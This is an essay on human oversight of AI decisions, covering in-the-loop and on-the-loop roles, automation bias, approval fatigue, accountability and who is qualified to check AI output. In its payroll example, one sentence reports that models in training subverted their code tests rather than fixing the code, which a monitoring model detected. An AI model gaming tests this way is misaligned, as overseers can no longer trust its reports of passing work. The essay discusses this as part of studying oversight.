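# Should a human stay in the loop for AI decisions, and who is qualified to oversee them?

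## What human oversight of AI decisions means, and what is disputed

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch an AI system while it is in use and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Hospitals, banks, employers and armed forces rely on it, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Most people know the idea as "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three fields: aviation, where the person's job is to prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where people's responses are used for further training.

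Johann Laux, who studies how the law can make oversight work, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people usually want human oversight because AI systems make mistakes. A hospital that uses AI to look for cancer on lung scans, for example, wants a trained radiologist or oncologist to check the result. Ali Shah, who advises companies on AI at Accenture, gave a reason that would hold even if AI systems rarely made mistakes: someone who applies for a bank loan expects somebody to be accountable for the answer. Laux also pointed to studies in which people trusted an AI system more once they heard that a human was in the loop, but that trust is misplaced if the human does the job badly.

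People disagree about whether a person should stand between an AI system and its decisions at all, and, separately, about who that person should be. Public discussion tends to settle the first question and skip the second. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), reported technology leaders' assurances that there will and must always be humans in the loop, but observed that nobody had settled who these humans are or where they fit. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, suspects the phrase serves as a catch-all reassurance because it brings to mind a capable, watchful person who will step in expertly. Anyone who accepts that picture has already assumed an answer to the second question.

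### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

One example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that came out of a research seminar in Germany, illustrates all the basic terms. An AI tool examines head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives each scan a probability score. If it misses a bleed, treatment comes late or never. If it raises a false alarm, a patient may undergo an unnecessary procedure.

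A *human in the loop* must approve or make each decision before it takes effect, as when the tool flags a scan and nothing further happens until a radiologist confirms the finding. A *human on the loop* watches the system act by itself and can stop or correct it, as when the tool alerts the surgical team and the radiologist monitors the alerts and can cancel any of them. If nobody is in a position to cancel an alert, the decision is *fully automated*. People may still set the tool's objectives and review its overall results, a role that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) labels "over the loop".

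The first two arrangements differ in what happens when the radiologist is away. If the alert waits for her, she is in the loop; if it goes out anyway, she is on the loop. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) makes the same distinction in causal terms. It describes a human in the loop as a gate, without whom the process yields no decision, and a human on the loop as a switch, who can redirect a process that runs without her. A tool that acts once she clicks "approve" and a tool that gives her thirty seconds to object may have nearly identical screens, but her silence blocks the alert in the first case and lets it through in the second. The same hospital might also use different arrangements for different decisions, letting the tool reorder the reading queue by itself but requiring a signature on every diagnosis.

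Ordinary usage is much looser than this. Baum and Laux note that computer scientists apply "human in the loop" both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. *Humanwashing* (2026) goes further, arguing that the usual definition of some human input "at some level" is too vague to mean anything in practice. That seems right about the slogan, but the narrower definitions above at least let us say what kind of oversight a given hospital has.

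### The operator, the overseer and what each knows

An *operator* is the person who uses the AI tool to do a task, such as an emergency doctor who looks at a flagged scan and decides on treatment. An *overseer* is the person responsible for detecting and correcting the system's failures. In the hospital that Gaube and colleagues describe, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time.

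One person can both use an AI tool and oversee it. A radiologist uses the tool when rejecting a false flag, and oversees it when reporting a run of similar ones. Baum and Laux consider this a problem because someone who must act for the process to run may lose the critical distance that checking requires. They therefore define oversight proper as an on-the-loop role. On their account, a radiologist who clicks "approve" on every scan without real judgment is in the loop but oversees nothing. Their terminology may not catch on, but the distinction between approving an output and checking it recurs in the evidence. With consumer AI tools, the same person nearly always has both roles. Mitchell and colleagues observe that chatbot providers tell users to check the answers, and that AI agents (systems that carry out many steps by themselves) ask users for permission as they go, so whoever wanted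 the task done must also check that it is safe.

Such a person needs two kinds of knowledge. *Domain expertise* is the ability to do or judge the task without the AI, in this case to find a bleed on an unmarked scan. *AI literacy* is knowledge of how AI systems work and how they fail, such as knowing that a tool's accuracy can drop when a hospital changes its scanners. The senior radiologist may never suspect drift despite reading scans superbly, and the safety officer may spot it in a table of error rates but be unable to read a scan. Gaube and colleagues accept either kind of person as an overseer, depending on the task.

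Practitioners interviewed by IT Brew for *What makes a good human in the loop?* wanted reviewers to understand both the work and the AI tool. Shawn Spooner, whose company uses AI to mock up billboards, said a tool might place a Nike advertisement in a non-sporting setting, and only someone who knows the client would see the mistake. Aron Lindberg, who teaches information systems, said reviewers must understand how the tool handles its data and where it is likely to make mistakes.

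Some people become overseers without anyone confirming that they have either kind of knowledge. For example, a junior doctor who likes a general-purpose chatbot might start showing it scans. He is a *self-selected operator*, someone who supervises a tool because he chose to use it.

### What oversight is for

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate human activity aimed at "sufficiently mitigating risks in the use of an AI system for a specific task". One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They often work within a larger organisation and use technical aids. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. The word "deliberate" matters because, under this framework, an organisation must designate overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure.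 The junior doctor using a chatbot is therefore not doing oversight in this sense, however careful he is.

The framework lists three aims, each more demanding than the last:

- **Handover.** A person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the scan tool crashes, the radiologist reads the scans herself, which she can do only if she knows what is going on and can still read scans unaided.
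- **Error detection.** The tool is running normally and has marked a scan clear. The radiologist has to notice that it is wrong and decide whether to override it. An *override* is any human decision that replaces the system's output, rightly or wrongly.
- **Synergy.** The radiologist and the tool together do better than either would alone.

Synergy depends on *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Both matter. In a hypothetical example, a tool classifies 1,000 scans and gets 50 wrong. A radiologist reviews them all and corrects 40 of the 50 errors, but she also reverses 60 correct results. The final count is 10 + 60 = 70 errors, 20 more than the tool would have made alone.

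In general, if a tool makes *E* errors in *N* cases, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the errors while wrongly reversing a share *w* of the correct results, she reduces the number of errors only when

*cE* > *w*(*N* − *E*).

In the example, the reviewer could have reversed about 4 per cent of the tool's correct results without lowering overall accuracy, but she reversed more than 6 per cent. If the tool had made only 10 errors and she had caught the same share of them, that limit would have been less than 1 per cent. A more accurate tool therefore leaves less room for mistaken overrides. The formula counts all errors equally, whereas a hospital would treat some as more serious than others. If her 40 corrections caught missed bleeds and her 60 mistakes only led to second looks at healthy patients, the review may well have been worthwhile. A definition based on harm is therefore better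 than one based on accuracy.

Pairing a human with an AI does not automatically produce better decisions than either would make alone. *Humanwashing* cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Poor design may be part of the reason. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes radiologists working with CheXpert, an AI model for reading chest X-rays. A doctor who disagreed with CheXpert could only accept or reject its conclusion, whereas two doctors who disagree can discuss the case and perhaps reach a diagnosis that neither had thought of.

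### Two ways that attention fails

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. For example, a radiologist who sees "no bleed" on the screen might miss a faint bleed that she would have caught on an unmarked image. A related effect is anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues report that people agree with an AI's decision more readily when they see it before forming their own.

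*Approval fatigue* is the decline of attention in people who must approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (Military Times, 2026) gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It kept halting with obscure error messages that rarely meant anything, and operators pressed "P" to proceed dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the software did malfunction, some of them pressed "P" again. There were six overdose accidents, three of them fatal. Pressing the key had become routine, so an operator could do it without trusting the machine much. Teaching operators that machines are fallible may therefore do little against approval fatigue, even if it helps against automation bias.

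### The main positions

The technology leaders whom Axios quoted say publicly that a human should stay in every consequential decision, and for now this is common practice. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treated a human in the loop as the current default. Many of them expected to move people from in the loop to on the loop as confidence grew, so their support is partly provisional. In one defence case, the human role was not provisional, because national law required human responsibility for lethal decisions regardless of the technology's capabilities.

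**One view is that humans should be removed where the machine does better.** *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), which concerns recruiting, sets out the standard version, which leaves people out where they lack the expertise, local knowledge or reaction time to respond well. Some in industry have moved partway toward this view. Amazon's Eric Brandwine told reporters that human review is not the gold standard, according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*.

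**One view is that humans should stay in the loop, but only if they are qualified.** *AI Is Not For Amateurs* (2026), a post on the education blog Curmudgucation, argues that AI is safe only for people who are already experts in the field where they use it. It concedes that expertise does not guarantee safe use, and cites a top-ranked lawyer who had to apologise to a judge for a filing full of AI errors.

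**One view is that everyone should use the tools and learn by using them.** Chatbot providers act on something like this view when they release a product to the public with a reminder to check its answers. The closest scholarly argument is an economic one. Autor (2024), in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, argues that AI could extend expertise to more workers, but this leaves open whether use alone teaches anyone to catch the tools' errors. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, warn that novices can now produce expert-level output without the usual training, and that many practitioners supervise work they could not do themselves.

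**Some want to move oversight from individuals to institutions.** Mitchell and colleagues object that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, and they want developers and employers to carry much more of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. Gaube and colleagues likewise spread oversight across several layers of an organisation. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA* reports a related view from IBM's executives, who want people to be accountable for every stage of an agent's development and deployment without approving each action.

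A person can hold several of these positions at once. For example, someone might want qualified radiologists involved in diagnosis, no human involved in ordering the queue, and an institution that audits both.

### What the evidence can show

Experiments come closest to settling whether human review helps. Researchers can give people the same cases with and without AI advice, plant wrong answers, and count the errors that remain. But participants usually know they are being studied, and a one-hour session is weak evidence of how well someone reviews the four-hundredth scan of a week.

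Surveys can show who uses AI tools and how confident they feel. Confidence is a poor guide to competence, so a survey that also tests its respondents is much more useful.

Records from courts, clinics and public agencies show how reviewers handle real decisions, but the records are easy to misread. A radiologist who accepts 99 per cent of a tool's results may be approving them without checking, or the tool may be very good. Distinguishing between the two requires the patients' later diagnoses.

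Case reports detail how a failure unfolded and what the person in charge knew at the time, but they cannot show how often such failures happen, because the news rarely covers errors that someone caught.

Legal texts establish what an organisation must do, but not whether the required oversight works. Laux imagined a company that gives its new overseer two sheets of paper saying that bias and errors are bad, then marks the instruction requirement as met. He said someone would have to test her afterwards to learn whether the instructions worked.

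## Arguments for and against keeping a human in the loop

The most common argument for a human in the loop is that a person can correct some of the AI's mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes how Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud without any human involvement. MIDAS sent questionnaires, often to mailboxes nobody was checking, and if the person didn't answer, the state began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong. Among accusations with a human reviewer, 44 per cent were wrong. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

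The comparison is imperfect because the cases that went to a reviewer may have differed from the rest. Still, when more than nine in ten accusations are false, a reviewer can hardly make things worse. Critics of human review can also cite the second figure, since the agency was wrong nearly half the time even with people checking.

### What lies outside the system's inputs

A person may also have information that the system lacks. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment by assuming that the patient can be given a blood transfusion if necessary. This is true for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions or a patient at a clinic that has no blood. A doctor who knows this can discount the estimate and improve the decision, even if she is much worse than the software at estimating risk.

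AI agents have a newer version of this problem. Fortune (2026) reported on research at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, into agents that reason for a long time without checking the system they are working on. Their assumptions about its state drift from reality, and they then issue commands based on them. A human reviewer could spot the mismatch by looking at the real system, but would probably miss it if they read only the agent's own summary before clicking "approve".

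Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, objects to relying on people in this way for two reasons. First, if an algorithm leaves out something essential, its owners should change it or stop using it. Second, he doubts that people can make up for the omission, because those who see a risk score tend to give risk more weight than they otherwise would, often without realising it. The first objection works for transfusions, which a designer could add as an input, but nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter. The second is harder to answer. Reviewers can also intervene too often, since every case is unusual in some way. A reviewer who adjusts every result loses the consistency that was one reason to use an algorithm.

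### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) set out the classic reasons to doubt that people can supervise machines well. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, and by "ironies" she meant results opposite to those expected. Designers automate a plant because they think the operator is inefficient and unreliable, but they leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. In practice, the operator monitors the automatic system and takes over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes operators worse at taking over and requires a kind of monitoring that people do badly.

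Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without use, a loss usually called *deskilling*. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings back and forth. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may be a beginner again. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Manual operators would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an emergency allows no time for that. Bainbridge was concerned that the people monitoring plants in her day were relying on skills from their years of manual work, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

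Watching an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

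A more basic problem is that the operator has to oversee a computer that the company installed because it does the job better. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The computer also decides faster and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to run the process, it is unclear why it should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree.

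Green agrees, and says that evaluating an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That is true of some tasks but not others, depending largely on whether the reviewer has an independent way to find the right answer. A judge who receives a defendant's risk score cannot look up whether the defendant will reoffend, but a lawyer who receives an AI-written brief can check that each cited case exists in far less time than it would take to write the brief. A radiologist is somewhere in between. She cannot look up the diagnosis, but the scan does not change while she reads it, and regular practice on unmarked scans could maintain her skill.

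Bainbridge expected plants to keep human operators, partly because some tasks cost too much to automate and partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without a human component. She therefore looked for ways to keep operators competent, such as a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

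She also observed that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. An organisation that buys an AI tool to save money on skilled staff seems unlikely to make that investment.

### Brandwine's case against repeated approvals

Bainbridge's operator has too little to do, whereas Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, is concerned about people who have too much. In *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, a June interview in The Register, Lyons (2026) quotes him as saying that people are "a little bit precious about humans" and that humans are not very consistent.

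Brandwine's argument relies on normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the normal way of working. His example, as The Next Web recounts it, is an emergency-room nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day. After weeks of false alarms her discipline slips, and eventually she misses a real emergency. He expects people who approve an agent's actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. The Therac-25 operators showed this same approval fatigue.

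He wants to replace these approvals with what he calls "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. Whoever deploys an agent must answer for any outage its scripts cause, even if nobody approved them.

Brandwine's employer has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Amazon uses agents and sells customers the cloud services to run their own, and every pause for approval makes agents slower and more expensive to use. He said openly that Amazon weighs the risk of untested software against the risk of falling behind and failing to deliver for customers. Amazon's commercial interest is a reason to want independent evidence, but it does not make him wrong, and the company's interests are mixed. AWS's *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems*, a write-up of a session at the company's 2025 conference,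 recommends checkpoints where a person verifies the outcome before the system proceeds.

The argument is strongest against requiring a person to approve every routine action. Brandwine describes an agent that is supposed to upgrade a database and gets stuck on the idea of deleting it and starting again. Someone who approves hundreds of actions a day might well let the deletion through. The same person would have a much better chance of stopping it if she received only a few requests a week, all for irreversible actions. Brandwine's point about human inconsistency also leaves out how the agents perform without human review. Depending on that performance, inconsistent people can still catch enough errors to be worth having.

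### Why strengths do not simply add up

Legislators often reason that people are good at some things and machines at others, so combining them should provide the strengths of both. People can bend a rule when the context demands it and explain their decisions. Algorithms are fast and consistent, and do not get bored. Crootof and colleagues call this reasoning the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Bainbridge had already reported complaints about such lists in 1983.

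Adding a person to a machine creates a new system, which can fail in ways that neither would alone. It is a mistake to assume that each keeps its qualities in the combination. The person may slow the machine down and bring her own biases to its consistent results, while the machine may work too fast for her to consider the context. Automation may also take away the easy parts of her job, which, as Bainbridge observed, can make the difficult parts harder.

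*Humans in the Loop* gives an example in which more human control made a system more dangerous, because nobody had designed it for that combination of human and machine. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel, and ten sailors died. The captain had been using the ship's new navigation system in manual mode because it had proved error-prone. He did not know that manual mode removed several safeguards and allowed crew members to transfer the steering to another station without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but the type was so small that neither of the two helmsmen noticed the mix-up.

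Combining human and machine judgment sometimes works. For some time, teams of a human and a computer played better chess than either could alone. Crootof and colleagues disagree among themselves about how far to trust machines, and they take no position on whether a person or an algorithm should make any given decision. They advise regulating the whole system, including the screen, the training and the time available, rather than only requiring that a person be present.

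### When review raises accuracy

The effect of a reviewer on accuracy depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Out of all cases, she then corrects a share *e·d* and spoils a share (1 − *e*)·*f*. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*,

and subtracting this from *e* gives the net change in accuracy:

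*e·d* − (1 − *e*)·*f*.

This is the earlier condition for 1,000 scans, written as rates instead of counts. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of its correct outputs.

| AI's error rate | Errors corrected, per 100 cases | Correct outputs spoiled, per 100 cases | Change in accuracy | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 points | 90.5% |
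| 2% | 1.0 | 4.9 | −3.9 points | 94.1% |

The reviewer is equally good in both rows, but she slightly improves the weaker AI's accuracy and considerably reduces the stronger one's. Setting the net change to zero gives the break-even point, *e* = *f*/(*d* + *f*), which for her is about 9.1 per cent. If the AI's error rate is below that, she lowers accuracy. To improve the accuracy of an AI that errs in 2 per cent of cases, she would have to limit her mistaken overrides to about 1 per cent of its correct decisions while still catching half of its errors.

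Michigan was at the opposite extreme. If 93 per cent of accusations are wrong, a reviewer could reject every correct one and still raise accuracy, as long as she also rejected about 8 per cent of the wrong ones.

In practice, the three numbers are not independent. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will usually correct more errors but also make more mistaken overrides. If she approves everything, *d* and *f* are both zero, and the organisation pays for a review that doesn't change accuracy. Bainbridge's work on attention also suggests that *d* may fall as the AI improves, since a person who rarely sees an error stops looking for one. The reviewer generally needs something extra to raise *d* without raising *f*, such as more time or a fact the AI lacked.

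#### When some errors matter more than others

To weigh errors by their seriousness, let *M* be the cost of an AI error that nobody corrects, *W* the cost of a mistaken override, and *k* the cost of reviewing one case. Review is then worthwhile when

*e·d·M* − (1 − *e*)·*f·W* > *k*.

If the reviewer's time is free, she is worth having alongside the 2 per cent AI when an AI error is more than 4.9 times as bad as a mistaken override. This could easily be true for the head scans described earlier.

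Rare catastrophes can make human review worthwhile. Suppose the same AI handles 10,000 cases and makes 200 errors, and that each error or mistaken override does 1 unit of harm. The AI alone does 200 units of harm. A reviewer who catches half the errors but makes 490 mistaken overrides raises the total to 590. Now suppose one of the 200 errors is a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. Without review, the total is 1,199. If the reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of catching the disaster, she lowers the expected total to about 1,090, even though she makes nearly five mistakes for every error she corrects.

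This only works if she is reasonably good at catching disasters. If her chance of catching this one is 20 per cent, perhaps because she has never seen anything like it, the expected total is about 1,390, and the AI would do better alone. The break-even chance is about 39 per cent. Her average performance is a poor guide to her chance of catching the disaster, which is one error in 200 and may look nothing like the others.

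An override can also cause a disaster. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. When the cooling water stopped circulating, the automatic system shut down the reactor and started backup pumps. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. If just one of the 490 mistaken overrides in the example were this serious, the reviewer would cause far more harm than she prevented. People who argue from rare disasters therefore need to consider those a reviewer might cause as well as those she might prevent.

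### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

People also want a human in the loop for reasons other than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that such a person might play, and one person may play several at once.

| Role | What the person is there for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix errors, allow for circumstances or counter bias | A doctor adjusts a risk estimate for a patient who refuses transfusions |
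| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot takes control when the autopilot puts the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | To give reasons | A judge explains the length of a sentence |
| Dignitary | To show respect for the person whom the decision affects | An official hears someone's circumstances before deciding |
| Accountability | To answer for the result | A physician has the final say on a diagnosis |
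| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about the risks | A reviewer whose presence ticks a box |
| Friction | To slow things down | A person signs off each high-speed stock trade |
| Warm body | To keep a job | A driver stays in an automated truck |
| Interface | To help people deal with the system | A tax adviser enters a client's details and explains the result |

A human in the loop may be there to correct errors, justify decisions or take the blame, and these roles require different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who is only there to take the blame needs no power at all. Someone who justifies a decision must understand how the system reached it, but need not be able to change it.

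Confusion arises when people defend one role for a human in the loop by appealing to another. For example, members of a profession who want to protect their jobs may say the public needs them to catch errors. If the aim is to catch errors, better algorithms might do so with fewer people. Crootof and colleagues do not reject protecting jobs as an aim, but they want people to state it openly so that others can weigh it against the harm a less accurate system may do.

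The argument from dignity has a strong and a weak form. The strong form holds that letting a machine make an important decision about someone reduces her to her data, and that only another human being can treat her as a person. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky has called this view "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". Another problem is that a reviewer who approves everything without reading the files does not seem to show anyone respect. The weak form holds that human reviewers matter because of what they do, such as listening to the applicant and giving reasons that the applicant can dispute. This is easier to defend, but an official who hears appeals might do these things just as well without reviewing every decision. Green replies that appeals put the burden on people who have already suffered harm, many of whom lack the knowledge or money to appeal.

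Dignity can also be an argument against human review. Being falsely accused of fraud is humiliating, so if human review produces more false accusations, it may protect some people's dignity at the expense of others'. Some decisions, such as whether to shoot down an incoming missile, raise no question of dignity.

### Accountability and the moral crumple zone

Someone harmed by a decision may want a person to answer for it. Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold the human in the loop responsible if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. But organisations can also put someone in the loop who has none of these.

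Elish calls the human operator nearest to an automated system a *moral crumple zone* when she takes the blame for a failure she could do little to prevent. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator may likewise absorb blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and bought it. Elish says this can happen by accident or on purpose.

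Her account of Three Mile Island shows how it works. The operators made the accident worse, but a relief valve had stuck open, and they had to infer the water level in the steam generator tank from an auxiliary tank, which misled them because it stayed full. The managers had known about faulty filters for weeks and chose to keep the reactor running. Early headlines still blamed human error, and the presidential commission, although it found systemic problems at the plant, wrote that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident.

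After the McCain collision, the Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the ship's navigation system on its destroyers.

According to Crootof and colleagues, if courts blame a system's operator when it fails, its designers have an incentive to keep an operator there even if she cannot affect the outcome. The Next Web reported that IBM has described human-in-the-loop arrangements as "liability laundering".

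The crumple zone is an objection to blaming powerless people, but it is compatible with the idea that someone should be accountable. Accountability may justify having a reviewer even if she does not raise accuracy. Consider a bank whose loan officer must sign every refusal. She may make no better decisions than the bank's AI, but the applicant has someone to ask for reasons, and the officer has a motive to complain if the tool keeps producing refusals she cannot explain. If she is like the reviewer in the example and 2 per cent of the AI's refusals are wrong, then by the formula the bank would make 3.9 more wrong decisions for every 100 refusals she reviews. Some people would accept those extra errors and others would not, but the bank should at least know how many to expect.

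A bank might also get accountability at lower cost by making a named executive responsible for its lending tool. Under Brandwine's similar arrangement, the person who deploys an agent answers for what it does without approving each step. Holding the executive responsible is often fairer too, because he has more power than the loan officer to fix or withdraw the tool. But only the loan officer can explain an individual refusal, so the case for keeping her depends on how much applicants value such explanations.

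### Green's objection that oversight legitimises flawed systems

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded they have two flaws. The first, a claim about measured effects, is that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. The second is that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms seem acceptable. If people believe a human will catch the mistakes, officials face less pressure to ask whether an agency should use the algorithm at all.

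Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, at sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning about them and left the decision to the judge. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory. If the score must not change any sentence, there is no reason to show it to a judge, and if it does change sentences, the court's worries still apply.

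Green also argues that human oversight lets agencies promote an algorithm and then shift responsibility to the people using it when it is criticised. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm as objective and precise, then described it as only a "second opinion" when the public became concerned. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent Black man after a false match from a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the investigators could have done better work, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

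Overseers may also fail for more ordinary reasons that their employers control. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green points out that overseers have many cases to review and little time. If an agency sets that pace and then blames reviewers for rushing, it is using them as a moral crumple zone.

Green writes that if policymakers do not trust an algorithm without frequent human overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. He does not want governments to remove people and let algorithms run alone, and he accepts combinations of the two that careful research shows to be better. This addresses one possible objection, that he asks too much of algorithms because a tool that is not good enough to work alone might still be useful to a person. In the worked example, the AI with a 10 per cent error rate did slightly better with a reviewer,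 and if an unaided official would be wrong 15 per cent of the time, the combination beats both the AI and the official working alone. Green disagrees with current policy mostly over the burden of proof, since he would make agencies produce evidence that a combination is better before they adopt an algorithm.

Even if oversight works perfectly, one remaining objection is that a good reviewer makes a system more accurate and therefore harder to oppose, when some people consider the system wrong in itself. Critics of police facial recognition, for example, object to the surveillance, and would object more if the matches were always right. Making the system harder to oppose counts against having a reviewer only if one agrees with the critics, and someone who wants the police to have facial recognition will see it as a benefit.

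## Arguments about who is fit to supervise AI

The value of a review depends on the reviewer, and with consumer AI tools that is usually whoever decided to use the tool. The argument against these self-selected operators runs as follows:

1. To tell whether an answer is right, a person needs knowledge that does not come from the answer itself.
2. The people keenest to hand a task to AI are often the least able to judge the result.
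3. When adoption is voluntary, the keenest people become the supervisors.
4. Voluntary adoption therefore tends to put the wrong people in charge.

Peter Greene, who writes Curmudgucation (and is not the Green who surveyed oversight policies), defends the first two premises. He says a language model copies the look and confidence of a medical report so well that an amateur might believe advice a cancer doctor would recognise as nonsense. His example for keenness is teachers who have AI write their lesson plans. Teachers work out what to teach by drafting an outline, so those who skip it still have to do that thinking when they check the AI's version. Greene bets that an expert who does this properly will spend longer than if she had written the plan herself. He thinks the teachers who find using AI easy are the least qualified to use it.

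*When the Machine Is Usually Right*, a Breakthrough Journal essay credited to Stein and three AI tools, describes an office worker who asks an AI assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable. She skims the confident answer and sends an email based on it. She may not know what a sound answer looks like, so she judges it by how well it reads. If it is wrong, she may have no way of noticing and so no reason to look again. Stein says AI has "democratized automation bias", which used to be mostly a problem for pilots, doctors and other trained people who could fall back on their own standards.

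Academic work supports parts of the argument. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that language models shift the work of evaluation onto users and also make it easier to skip. On the third premise, Haber (2026) argues in the Arizona State Law Journal that institutions oversaw earlier AI systems, whereas individual professionals now adopt generative AI by themselves, and their errors spread into court opinions, academic databases and clinical protocols. A hospital that buys an AI scan reader at least has to decide who will use it, but people can open a chatbot without anyone choosing them for the task.

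### What a person needs to know to check an answer

*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that language models produce plausible text, so a reader cannot establish that it is reliable by looking at its surface. But checking a task may require much less knowledge than doing it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a blog post about which tasks AI will learn, Wei compares how long things take to do and to check. A team of engineers may need years to build a website like Instagram, but anyone can see whether it works. Adding two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as long to check as to do. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

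An easy case is a payroll clerk who cannot program and asks an AI for a script that calculates weekly pay. She can check the script using her own knowledge of payroll. Staff earn £15 an hour for the first 40 hours and one and a half times that for overtime, so she works out by hand that someone who did 46 hours should get 40 × 15 + 6 × 22.50 = £735. If the script returns £690, it has ignored the overtime rate, and she has found the error without reading any code. She can also run last month's hours through the script and compare the results with the payslips.

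Her check covers only the cases she thinks of, so the script may still go wrong for someone who works on a public holiday. The totals also would not reveal that the script copies everyone's bank details to a shared folder. And an AI can sometimes pass a test without doing the task. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites an experiment in which models in training learned to subvert the tests for their code instead of fixing the code. This was discovered only because another model was monitoring their reasoning.

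Stein's office worker has a harder job. Suppose the clause bars her from joining a competitor for a year, and the AI says it is unenforceable and cites three cases. She can find out in minutes whether the cases exist, much as Yang (2026), in *LLM’s Verification Problem*, suggests clicking a web address to see whether it is real. Then she has to read them to see whether the judges said what the AI claims, which a careful non-lawyer might manage. But she also needs to know whether a later ruling overturned them, whether they apply where she works, and whether other cases go against her. If the AI left out a case, she would have to do the legal research herself to find it, and the AI would have saved her very little work.

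A patient who asks an AI about his symptoms has the same problem, because the answer may omit his disease. He may not learn of the mistake for months.

Even when checking is possible, it can cost far more than producing the answer. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written misinformation, two cheap models produced false articles for about 0.1 cents each, while verifying each one with an AI fact-checker cost over 20 cents. That cost recurs because every reader who wants to be sure has to check again.

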